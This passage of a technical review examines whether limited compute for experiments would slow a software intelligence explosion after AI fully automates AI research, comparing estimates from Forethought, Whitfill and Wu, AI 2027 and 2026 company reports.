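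Davidson accepted that the limit would apply to some extent, but he didn't believe it would be so severe. Applied to other sciences, the formula would imply that expanding research stops helping beyond some point, which he said had never happened in practice. He also thought that the formula underestimates how much better and faster experiments could become, and that its constant has to be picked carefully to make the slow aliens much slower than people but superintelligences only a little faster. His comparison with other sciences is weaker than it sounds, because they expanded over decades and had time to work through their sequences of experiments.

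Ho and Whitfill make a related criticism of the standard equation for research, which puts no hard limit on how much work can happen at once. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the effect of research effort depends on how good software already is, so a sudden increase in researchers can't immediately improve it without limit. This equation is harder to estimate than the standard one.

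Using more chips on each experiment would sometimes shorten the sequence. If an experiment takes a tenth of the time on ten times as many chips, a company can run its experiments one after another and still complete as many per month as it would by running them at the same time. But training runs usually don't speed up that much, because moving data between chips takes time. AutomatedCorp's 50 years are years of thinking, and Greenblatt and Lifland warn readers not to imagine it doing a five-year training run in that time.

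Chan and colleagues report that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back an automated company. The most important one they identify is the training run. A company could avoid some of the wait for new models by repeatedly improving one it has already trained, but they consider it unclear how much.

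## Whether the scarce input is compute or large experiments

Better software lets the same chips run more experiments. In Forethought's April note, Davidson argues that this undermines the whole objection that compute is a bottleneck. When training algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a test model of a given ability with half the compute, so the same chips can run twice as many tests. They can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs to research then grow on fixed hardware, whereas the sceptic had assumed that the number of experiments couldn't.

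Suppose a company can afford 1,000 experiments a month, each of which trains a small model to a fixed standard. After software has improved a hundredfold, the company can afford 100,000. AI labour has grown a hundredfold too, so each AI researcher still has as many experiments as before. The substitution parameter ρ then stops mattering, because it only describes what happens when one input outgrows the other. (The initial 900-fold jump in labour when ASARA starts work is a separate matter, since better software doesn't reverse it.)

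### Experiments close in size to the largest runs

The sceptic can reply that these extra experiments are the wrong size. A test on a small model may have been informative when the leading models were small too, but may reveal little about how to improve models a hundred times as capable. On this view, only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those that use a set share of the compute of the largest training run. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson sets the share at 1%, which gives:

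E = 100 × total compute / compute of the frontier training run

A company with enough compute in a year for three frontier runs could instead run 300 such experiments. The formula doesn't include software, because more efficient algorithms make both the experiments and the frontier run more powerful, so the ratio between the two doesn't change.

The first of Davidson's two answers is that researchers might not need near-frontier experiments, because they could extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute. The fractions have to keep shrinking for this to work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate raises the number of experiments the company can run once, but doesn't make that number keep growing. For example, if experiments a thousandth the size of the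 frontier run are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many.

Davidson's second answer is that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years, but it did not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute during that time, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly.

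This argument is weaker than it looks, because research labour was growing at the same time. Davidson guesses that labour grew about a hundredfold over the decade, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and falling average quality, while E at a single company shrank slightly or stayed level. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weights today, a tenfold rise in labour would have more than tripled research input even if E had halved. A sceptic can therefore explain why progress didn't slow down.

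However, this explanation implies a lower β. If software improved threefold a year for ten years, it improved about 59,000-fold, while research input rose only 3.4-fold. Ideas can't have become much harder to find, or progress would have slowed. These figures imply a β of about 0.11, less than half the August median of 0.25, so a fizzle would be more gradual. With labour abundant and E fixed, each doubling of software would take 8% longer than the last, rather than the 19% implied by the median. After a thousandfold improvement, the pace would still be nearly half its starting rate.

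Davidson came to see the near-frontier version as the more plausible form of the objection, partly because it withstands Greenblatt's historical argument better. It also explains why companies keep spending more on compute as chips get cheaper, since they have to buy more just to keep E constant. And it doesn't imply that hiring was pointless. With ρ at −0.4 and E constant, a tenfold rise in labour lowers the labour exponent from 0.72 to 0.5, so compute becomes more of a bottleneck but extra researchers are still useful. Davidson thought this sounded roughly realistic.

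### How fast the number of experiments must grow

The two sides can be treated as extremes of one assumption. Suppose that, on fixed chips, the number of useful experiments grows as S^φ, where S is the level of software. If only near-frontier experiments count, φ is 0. If experiments at a fixed level of ability are good enough, φ is 1. Putting this into the August equation gives:

growth rate of S = constant × F(S, S^φ)^λ × S^(−β)

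Here F is the production function that combines labour, which grows in proportion to S, with experiments. When ρ is below 0, F eventually grows only as fast as its slower input. For any φ up to 1 that input is experiments, so in the long run:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λφ − β)

The labour exponent α has dropped out and φ has taken its place. Progress accelerates if λφ is greater than β. (If φ were above 1, labour would be the slower input and the condition would be λ > β.)

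Research input could quickly come to depend mainly on the number of experiments, as it would in the long run. At ρ = −0.2, about four-fifths of any further rise in research input would already depend on the number of experiments after ASARA's 900-fold jump in labour.

With the August medians of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, φ has to be above 0.42. But that β comes from an equation in which better software doesn't reduce the compute an experiment needs. If better software did reduce it in the past, the savings offset part of the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and the true β is higher. With α at 0.5, the offset is λ × (1 − α) × φ, or 0.3φ, so β becomes 0.25 + 0.3φ. The threshold for φ then doubles to 0.83.

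| φ | Size of a useful experiment after software improves 1,000-fold, starting at 1% of the frontier run | Long-run change in each doubling time, β = 0.25 | The same, β re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% longer | 19% longer |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 3% shorter | 7% longer |
| 1 | 0.001% | 22% shorter | 3% shorter |

The last column is less favourable to an explosion than Davidson's argument suggests. Even when φ is 1, experiments that need less compute only restore the slight acceleration of the August median. They stop a negative ρ from undoing that result but don't improve on it, because human researchers also benefited from such experiments. When φ is 0.5, re-estimating β turns an explosion into a fizzle.

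At φ = 0, no plausible values of the other parameters produce an explosion. Ho and Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that if research can't keep growing without more experiment compute, and that compute is fixed, research input becomes proportional to compute, however high the returns to research are. Whitfill and Wu reach the same conclusion in their own model when the inputs are complements. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

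In the comments on the forum version of Whitfill and Wu's study, one reader objected that an explosion is possible even if the two inputs are complements, because doubling software efficiency doubles both. Another worked through the mathematics with separate efficiencies for experiments and labour, and concluded that complementarity matters only if one efficiency can grow explosively and the other can't.

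The two efficiencies needn't rise together. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are trained models being run, and a technique that reduces the compute needed to run models may not reduce the compute needed to train them. This could keep φ below 1 even if near-frontier experiments are unnecessary. But experiments might become more like the work of AI researchers if research shifts from testing network designs to producing training data.

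*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that no value of ρ can settle the question. The production function describes what today's labour and compute achieve together. An explosion depends on whether the resulting ideas make the same inputs more productive later, which could happen even if Epoch's ρ of −0.4 is right. This is correct, but a sceptic who thinks φ is 0 denies that new ideas make experiment compute more productive in the way an explosion requires.

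### How far small experiments can replace large ones

The value of φ depends on whether researchers can learn from experiments that are ever smaller relative to the models they want to improve. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from much smaller runs, which is some evidence that they can, but it was predicting how a known method would perform at a larger size. Choosing between new methods is harder, because the best method at a small size may not be the best at a large one.

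*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly quadrupled when the training run grew thirtyfold. A researcher who tested only at the smaller size would have badly underestimated the transformer. Testing at both sizes would have been enough to guess that the advantage would keep growing, but only larger runs could confirm it.

Josephson found that the improvements most valuable at scale also need the most compute to find and validate, which suggests a lower φ. If that pattern holds, a company that relied on small experiments would make many discoveries but miss the most important ones. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic, noting in March that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. This shows that a given experiment needs less compute over time, but not that it remains informative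 as models improve.

Small experiments can still help by showing which ideas are worth testing in a large one. Suppose a company can run 300 near-frontier experiments a year and one idea in 50 works. If it picks ideas at random, it finds six that work. If small experiments raise the success rate among the ideas it picks to one in five, it finds 60. Even with perfect screening, it would find only 300. Better screening can therefore make research up to 50 times as productive in this example, but after that the company needs more large experiments or ideas that each bring a bigger improvement. In the equation, φ would be above 0 for a while and then fall towards 0.

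Davidson suggests that extrapolation may also have a limit, because researchers might learn nothing from experiments that use a billionth of the compute of a frontier run. If useful experiments start at 1% of the frontier run and φ is 1, they would shrink to a billionth after software had improved ten-million-fold. That is seven of the eleven orders of magnitude of improvement that Davidson and Houlden expect before software reaches its limits, so an explosion could go a long way before experiments became too small to be useful.

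A company could also avoid the problem for a time by keeping its frontier models at the same level of ability. If it uses each gain in efficiency to train an equally capable model with less compute, the frontier run shrinks and E grows. Each of its AI researchers would need less compute, so it could run more of them, but they would be no smarter. A commenter on the forum version suggested that the company could do this for a while and then set its enormous AI workforce to developing superintelligence. Whitfill and Wu had already raised the possibility of freezing the frontier, though they said it needed more thought. But the company would eventually have to train a far more capable model than any it had tested, and would discover only then which of its methods failed at that scale.

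Ho and Whitfill propose testing directly whether compute or large experiments are the scarce input, by studying how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Checking this at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Until such tests are done, newer models have to allow for either answer. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, treat experiment compute as a separate input to algorithmic research and its scarcity as one way the feedback loop could weaken.

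### Evidence from four companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu's two elasticities, one for total research compute and one for near-frontier experiments, come from data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. (Those years add up to 25 observations, although the main regressions use 27.)

Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from financial statements, which covered DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used what each company's cloud provider charged to rent the chips the company was probably using, adjusted for how many operations those chips perform. Training compute comes from Epoch AI's list of notable models. If a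 company released no major model in a given year, they reused the previous year's figure. They set research compute at a third of training compute in every case.

For total compute, they fitted this equation:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Here σ is the elasticity, and each company has its own constant to allow for lasting differences between companies. The near-frontier version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. The price of an experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the experiment's size. Because that size grows with the size of the frontier run, the equation also includes log(training compute) as a control.

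The table gives the results from the August 2025 version of Whitfill and Wu's paper. The first number in brackets is the standard error. The second is another estimate of that error, which allows for guesswork in the data and is larger in most cases.

| Data or method | σ for total compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 (0.34, 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18, 0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67, 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46, 0.57) |
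| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45, 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13, 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56, 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28, 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10, 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12, 0.16) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The two columns differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee. They then spend three times as much on compute for each dollar of wages. Spending a larger share of the budget on compute because it has become cheaper is a sign that compute and labor are substitutes.

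Now suppose the frontier run grew tenfold over the same period. A near-frontier experiment then costs five times as much as before, even though each operation costs half as much. If research compute also grew tenfold, the company can run the same number of experiments as before, but its staff has grown by two-thirds. Experiments per employee have therefore fallen by only 40% despite a fivefold rise in price, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.3. A company that could easily replace experiments with staff would have cut back much further. The regression on the real data gives an elasticity close to zero.

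In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu said that if they had to choose, they would choose the near-frontier result. They argued that if the equation for total compute were correct, adding training compute as a control shouldn't have changed the coefficient on prices, but the coefficient changed enormously. They conceded that this argument was far from conclusive, since a control can make an estimate worse if both equations are wrong. The August version repeats the argument and notes that the data for total compute are better, but doesn't state a preference.

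### Problems with the estimates

The method assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and chips every year. A commenter on the forum version doubted this, guessing that extra researchers were worth about 2.5 times as much to Anthropic as extra chips, although it spent only 0.28 times as much on researchers as on chips. In a standard model with an elasticity of 1, those two ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of nine. The reply cited OpenAI's reported 2024 spending, which gives a spending ratio of 0.7 but still leaves a gap of more than threefold.

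Slow hiring could explain part of the gap. New staff need training and managers, so a fast-growing company may be unable to hire as many people as it wants, however much it pays. The commenter also suggested that companies buy chips because they bring in revenue or to have them ready when AI can automate research. Some chips, the commenter added, come through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic rather than at market prices. All of these would raise compute per employee for reasons unrelated to how well chips replace people, so the estimated elasticity for total compute could be too high. The reply accepted that adjustment costs and bulk discounts would bias the estimate, and suggested controlling for the previous year's staff numbers.

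Cheaper experiments raise a further problem for the estimate of 2.58. If software lets each chip run more experiments, the price of an experiment of fixed ability has fallen much faster than the price of compute, and the shift towards compute looks small compared with that fall. Whitfill and Wu agreed. When they assumed that software efficiency doubled every eight months, the elasticity fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The August paper reports the same figure in its appendix for adjusted compute prices and calls the results "qualitatively similar", but an elasticity below 1 implies that labour and compute are mild complements rather than substitutes. The corresponding ρ is about −0.12, which is inside Davidson's preferred range but also statistically compatible with 0.

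The adjusted equation in the forum reply seems to contain a mistake, however. When software doubles the number of experiments a chip can run, it halves the price of each experiment and doubles the number that the company runs on its existing chips, but the equation changes only the price. If the data follow smooth trends, the estimates of 2.58 and 0.89 imply that changing both would give an elasticity of about 1.5. Adding the same growth to quantity and price can move an elasticity above 1 closer to 1, but not below it. This criticism therefore weakens the case for substitutes but doesn't overturn it, provided that the original estimate was sound.

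The same adjustment leaves the near-frontier estimate unchanged, because software cancels out of the ratio between research and training compute. But the estimate has a more basic weakness, which is that Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of near-frontier experiments in their data never changes. They warn in a footnote that the result "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The equation also explains 98% of the variation partly because training compute appears on both sides.

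A commenter noted that OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, enough to train about 50 models the size of GPT-4, and suspected that much of this went to experiments. If so, OpenAI could have run far more near-frontier experiments that year than the assumed ratio allows.

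## How much faster research would go at the moment of full automation

The AI researchers start with only the chips that their human predecessors had, so Davidson and Houlden assume that 900 times as much labour speeds up research by less than 900 times. In their simulation, software progress jumps to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace when ASARA is deployed, with a median of 8. Limited compute therefore affects the August model through both r and this initial speed-up.

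Doubling the initial speed-up halves the time that every later stage takes and doubles the peak pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling would take about six weeks at a speed-up of 2, 11 days at 8 and three days at 32. A company that kept up the median starting pace of 8 for a year, without accelerating, would make eight years of software progress, equal to four years of AI progress at the recent overall rate.

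In February, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) had reported estimates from 2 to 20 in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* and called them very speculative. They imagined research staff growing from a few hundred people to the equivalent of millions, a much bigger increase than 900-fold. They still expected that the time needed to run experiments and train models would limit the gain.

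### Interviews with five researchers

The most direct evidence comes from interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers spoke to five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whom they found through their professional networks. They asked each one to imagine a company where AI did all the work, with the same thirtyfold gains in staff and speed later used for ASARA in the August paper, and to estimate how long a given amount of AI progress would take there. If a researcher named compute as a bottleneck, the interviewers asked how much each of a list of workarounds would help.

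The table gives the answers as multiples of normal speed. The second column uses the shortest period for which each researcher gave an estimate.

| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about the same as for bugs |
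| 3 | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively speeds things up" | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 3 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

The answers for overall progress have a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to get a software speed-up of 10, because they attribute only half of recent progress to software. The exact figure is 9, because hardware would keep contributing its half at the old pace. The tiny sample matters more than this correction, since leaving out Researcher 3 lowers the mean to 3.5 and the corrected software speed-up to 6.

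Multiplying each researcher's itemised answers together gives totals with a geometric mean of 14, which Davidson and Houlden double to 28. This number is much less reliable. Researcher 3's four answers multiply to between 400 and 20,000, while Researcher 1's multiply to 1.9 and Researcher 5's to about 1.5. Two researchers gave some answers in words, so someone had to convert them to numbers before averaging. Most of the figures also cover only the experimental part of a project. The gains probably overlap too, because a team that stops running badly designed experiments has fewer bugs left to fix.

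Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much smaller experiments would help, with estimates ranging from 5% to tenfold. Coding takes up most of the time in small experiments, so fast AI coders could run many more of them. But one researcher warned that some techniques only work at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3.

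The interviewers' scenario was also more generous than the August one, because compute kept growing at its recent rate and the company got extra chips to run the AI copies. Researcher 1 thought three years of progress would take two. If compute grows fourfold a year, the company in that scenario would have sixteen times as much compute by the end of those two years.

The interviewers also did not ask about the first day of full automation. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress to take about four months but ten years of progress to take three or four years, so the speed-up would fall from 10 to about 3 over the longer period. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to rise. Forethought adds that the five researchers probably best represent those who already expect fairly quick progress over the next decade.

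### What less compute would cost a researcher

Another way to estimate the speed-up is to ask how much less researchers would get done with less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) do this in *Takeoff Forecast*, a research supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario of how AI might overtake human researchers within a few years. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast but uses the same chips has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. If that reduces the researcher's progress per hour of thought only a little, most of the thirtyfold gain remains.

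Kokotajlo and Lifland start with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 0.6 times their current speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 to 1. Researchers at leading AI companies probably depend more on compute, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the figure to 0.4 for them. From that, they estimate that a thirtyfold cut in compute would leave 22% of normal speed. Multiplying 22% by 30 gives about 7, and they multiply that by 3 for having 30 copies of each researcher, which gives 21.

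Davidson and Houlden correctly report that the polled researchers expected to be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, but the estimate of 21 assumes they would be 60% slower. Using the poll's median, with the same proportional loss for each further cut in compute, would give about 42. The factor of 3 is also a guess, based on a list of things extra copies could do, such as watching experiments as they run and stopping them early. Its 90% range of 1.5 to 6 is enough to move the total between about 10 and 42.

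The poll offers weak evidence of complementarity. The same six people thought that ten times as much compute would make them only 1.18 times as fast, whereas at ρ = 0, where gains and losses are symmetrical, it should make them 1.67 times as fast. But six people are too few to estimate ρ, and in a larger Twitter poll of 185 people, the estimated speedup from ten times the compute was between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the high end.

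### Estimates for two other systems

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate speed-ups by listing what AI labour could improve, but for two systems other than ASARA. The weaker one, a superhuman coder, does all the coding as well as the company's best programmer and at 30 times the speed, with 30 times as many copies as there are researchers. People still choose the experiments.

| Source of speed-up for the superhuman coder | Factor |
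|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the most urgent project | 1.5–3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2–2 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2–2 |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1–1.5 |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8–1 |

The first factor shows how faster coding can save compute. A company today splits its chips among several teams, partly because a single team with all the chips would leave them idle while it wrote code. If AI writes the code almost instantly, the most important project can temporarily use nearly all the chips and progress several times as fast.

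Together the factors come to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5. All the ranges are their own guesses. In later work, they are less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), better coding helps less and less as a project runs short of experiment compute, so further gains have to come mostly from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

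The stronger system is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher at everything and has the same thirtyfold advantages in speed and number. Adding factors for better experiments and better taste gives a speed-up of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that this "feels too high" and use 25 instead. Davidson and Houlden list 417 without mentioning that Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected it.

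The 25 comes from two other calculations. One multiplies the 21 from the compute poll by 2.5, because every copy is now as good as the company's best researcher, and then reduces the result because the copies lack diversity, which gives 26. The other doubles the mean of 5 from the March 2024 interviews to get software progress and multiplies by the same 2.5, which gives roughly 24. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks because both use the same 2.5, and the second adds no new evidence because it reuses interviews that Davidson and Houlden already count.

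The factor of 2.5 is based on estimates from eight of the forecasters' friends, who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that today's companies lie halfway between the two in proportional terms, which leaves a factor of 2.5 to gain. ASARA is only as good as the average employee, so its rough equivalent is 25 divided by 2.5, or 10.

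### The economic model and the choice of 8

Davidson and Houlden also estimate the speedup with their own equation. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or about 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast doesn't duplicate any work, so λ doesn't apply to that gain, which speeds up progress by a further factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, the two gains make progress about 15 times as fast.

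This calculation is very sensitive to α. The speed-up would be 6 with α at a third, as budget shares suggest, and 59 with α at three-quarters. Davidson and Houlden assume α rather than measuring it, so the figure of 15 follows from their assumptions and isn't independent evidence.

They choose a median of 8, lower than most of these results, because less capable AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time ASARA arrives. They don't quantify this effect. In the August equation, the figure would fall from 15 to 8 if software had improved about twelvefold with no matching growth in staff or chips. They expect software to improve roughly a thousandfold by 2030, partly matched by such growth, so the cut seems reasonable.

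The median also happens to match the result of the equation used in the rest of the simulation. That equation applies λ to all labour, including the part that comes from speed, so a 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 900^0.3, or 7.7, times as fast.

But the simulation doesn't enforce this agreement. It draws the initial speed-up separately from p, although p is meant to measure how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour. If p is 0.15, the lowest value in the range, a 900-fold increase in labour should make progress only 2.8 times as fast, yet the simulation can pair that value with an initial speed-up of 32. In such a run, compute severely limits progress after ASARA arrives but barely limits it at the moment of arrival.

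### What a speed-up of 8 implies about substitution

The production function in Forethought's April note gives the speed-up for any value of ρ. The table starts from today's labour and compute, weighted equally, and raises labour 900-fold. It shows the results with no adjustment for duplicated work, with λ applied only to the 30 parallel copies, and with λ applied to the whole research input, as in the August simulation.

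| ρ | No duplicated work | λ on parallel copies only | λ on the whole research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 15 | 7.7 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 11 | 5.5 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Value of ρ that gives 8 | −0.26 | −0.18 | about 0 |

If researchers never duplicate one another's work, a speed-up of 8 implies a ρ of about −0.26, a stronger bottleneck than any in Davidson's preferred range of −0.2 to 0. The ceiling on the speed-up would then be about 15, so ASARA would reach more than half of the maximum pace on its first day. If λ applies to the whole research input, a speed-up of 8 implies no ceiling.

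So the median could describe a company that is badly short of chips or one whose researchers mostly get in each other's way. Research would go equally fast at both on the first day of full automation, but the pace could then rise at most about twofold at the first company, whatever the value of r, while at the second it could keep rising for as long as r stays above 1. Davidson and Houlden simulate only the second kind of company.

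The simulation's initial speed-ups range from 2 to 32. If no work is duplicated, a ρ of −1 would give a speed-up of 2, and a ρ of 0 would give slightly less than 32. Each doubling within the range is equally likely, so nearly a third of simulated runs start more slowly than the manufacturing-style value of −0.4 would imply. The simulation therefore gives substantial weight to the sceptical view that the initial jump would be small.

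These conversions also depend on compute's weight today. If that weight is two-thirds rather than a half, the speed-up without duplicated work falls from 30 to about 10 at ρ = 0 and from 10 to about 4 at ρ = −0.2. A speed-up of 8 would then be close to the figure for ρ = 0, where the speed-up has no ceiling, even without duplicated work.

### What partial automation showed in 2026

Companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does, although none has automated all of it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 that September, however, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

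OpenAI's "Research acceleration", also from September 2026, describes a similar stage. By its own measurements, the company had built an automated research intern, a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

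People disagree a lot about what measurements of AI capabilities imply (METR, 2025). Anthropic's two findings together imply little about whether compute is already holding AI researchers back. To see why, suppose that Claude does its 26% of the work instantly and people do the other 74% at their usual speed. Research labour then becomes 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as productive. Before any loss from duplicated work, that makes progress 16% faster whether ρ is 0 or −0.4.

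Progress should therefore not have doubled yet, even without a compute bottleneck. On the same assumptions, it would double only once AI did 75% of the work if ρ is 0, or 81% if ρ is −0.4. The two values of ρ give substantially different results only after labour has grown far more than it has so far.

Even with much more automation, a slowdown caused by the tasks people still do could look exactly like one caused by a shortage of compute. Suppose a company's research goes 2.4 times as fast as before. That could mean that people still do a tenth of the work and ρ is −0.4, or that they still do a sixth of it and there is no ceiling. To tell which, the company would need to know the remaining human share very precisely, and a share of hours or of projects may not be the right measure. In interviews by Epoch AI, researchers described choosing hypotheses and planning as vital but said these took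 relatively little time, while coding and debugging took much more. AI could therefore take over most of the hours while a few people making decisions still limit how fast research goes.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a more useful measure, which compares how much 1% more AI labour would speed up progress with how much 1% more human labour would. They say the transition to AI-driven research begins when the first effect passes a tenth of the second and ends when it passes nine-tenths. A company could estimate this measure by varying the number of AI agents on comparable projects while keeping staff and chips constant. Companies' totals for 2026 don't provide such a comparison, because the companies kept buying chips as their AI systems improved. The extra experiments those chips allowed could hide a bottleneck that would appear as soon as the chip supply stopped growing.

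## The chance of a fizzle or an explosion under each assumption

Measurements from 2026 don't yet distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of human decisions, so any probability of an explosion still depends mostly on assumptions about fixed compute. Forethought's three analyses give several such probabilities, but for different events.

| Source | Event | Treatment of fixed compute | Chance |
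|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, March | Each doubling of software takes less time than the last | Lower r | "at least decently likely" |
| Forethought, April | Effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year | Possible ceiling on speed (ρ below 0) | 10–40% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August | Progress accelerates, at least at first, after the initial speed-up | Lower r, no ceiling | about 60% |
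| The same | Three years of AI progress in one year | The same | about 60% |
| The same | Ten years of AI progress in one year | The same | about 20% |

The March event and the first August event are nearly the same because both require r to be above 1. Eth and Davidson's range for r with fixed hardware runs from 0.5 to 2. If r were as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2, the chance of acceleration would be 50%, but they never call the range a probability distribution.

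The two August figures are both 60% only by coincidence. The first is the share of the sampled range of r that lies above 1, however fast progress is. The second is the chance of a certain amount of progress within a year, whether or not progress is accelerating.

The April event is also defined by its size, about five years of AI progress at the recent rate. In the August model, the chance of three years of progress is 57% and the chance of ten is 18%. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 40% for five years, which is the top of the April range. The two estimates are therefore fairly consistent, since Davidson's April range allows for a ceiling on speed and the August model has none.

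### The August simulation

Davidson and Houlden use a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random. Each run draws an initial speed-up between 2 and 32, an r between 0.4 and 3.6, and a p between 0.15 and 0.6, with every doubling within those ranges equally likely. It also draws the distance to the effective limits uniformly from between 6 and 16 years of AI progress.

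The run then applies the doubling-time rule while r falls towards zero at the limits. Experiment compute never changes, and ρ is 0 in every run, so uncertainty about a hard ceiling doesn't affect the results. A run counts as a success if any period of the stated length contains enough progress, even if that period comes after the first year.

| Version | 3 years in 1 year | 3 years in 4 months | 10 years in 1 year | 10 years in 4 months |
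|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With a gradual boost | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The paper compares the two variants with baselines of 56% and 17% rather than 57% and 18%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

For a sense of scale, they note that three years separated GPT-2 from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. They think thirty years of progress in one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains or a major paradigm change.

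The paper's stated conversions are not quite consistent. Davidson and Houlden say they convert the distance to the limits at four doublings per year of AI progress, which puts the most distant limits 64 doublings away. But they also assume that software has been doubling every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress. Software alone would then need 80 doublings to produce ten years of AI progress, so no run could produce that much, yet the paper reports that 18% do.

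At eight doublings per year, the limits would be 48 to 128 doublings away. A rough calculation using that range gives a figure close to the published 57%, so the simulation probably uses eight. With eight doublings per year and every input at its median, the first year brings a little over four years of progress, compared with about three at four doublings per year. The pace peaks at a third above its starting level, compared with 16% above if the limits are 44 doublings away.

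### What the two variants change

The chance of ten years of AI progress in one year is slightly higher in the retraining variant, even though the company uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs, which should make an explosion less dramatic.

The reason is probably the formula. If the normal rule multiplies the doubling time by 2^x, the variant multiplies it by 2^(x/(1 + |x|)). The new exponent is always closer to zero, so progress speeds up less and slows down less. The difference is large near the effective limits. When r has fallen to 0.1, a doubling normally takes 6.5 times as long as the one before, but only 1.7 times as long with retraining. Davidson and Houlden justify the variant by arguing that a company can allow more time for training as progress slows. That's reasonable for an ordinary slowdown, but longer training shouldn't help much when there is almost nothing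 left to improve.

The gradual-boost variant begins before ASARA, while compute is still growing and AI speeds up research only slightly. Because it starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and the limits to between 9 and 19 years of progress. The chance that r starts above 1 rises to 74%.

They suggest that these more generous inputs explain the more dramatic results, and they say their overall conclusion still holds. It holds for three years of progress, but 32% is high for an event that the paper calls "somewhat unlikely (~20%)". The variant also can't show what would happen if the chips stayed fixed throughout, because growing compute produces the boost.

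### Changing the cut to r

The chance of initial acceleration depends only on the distribution of r. If r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from a third of its median m to three times m, then:

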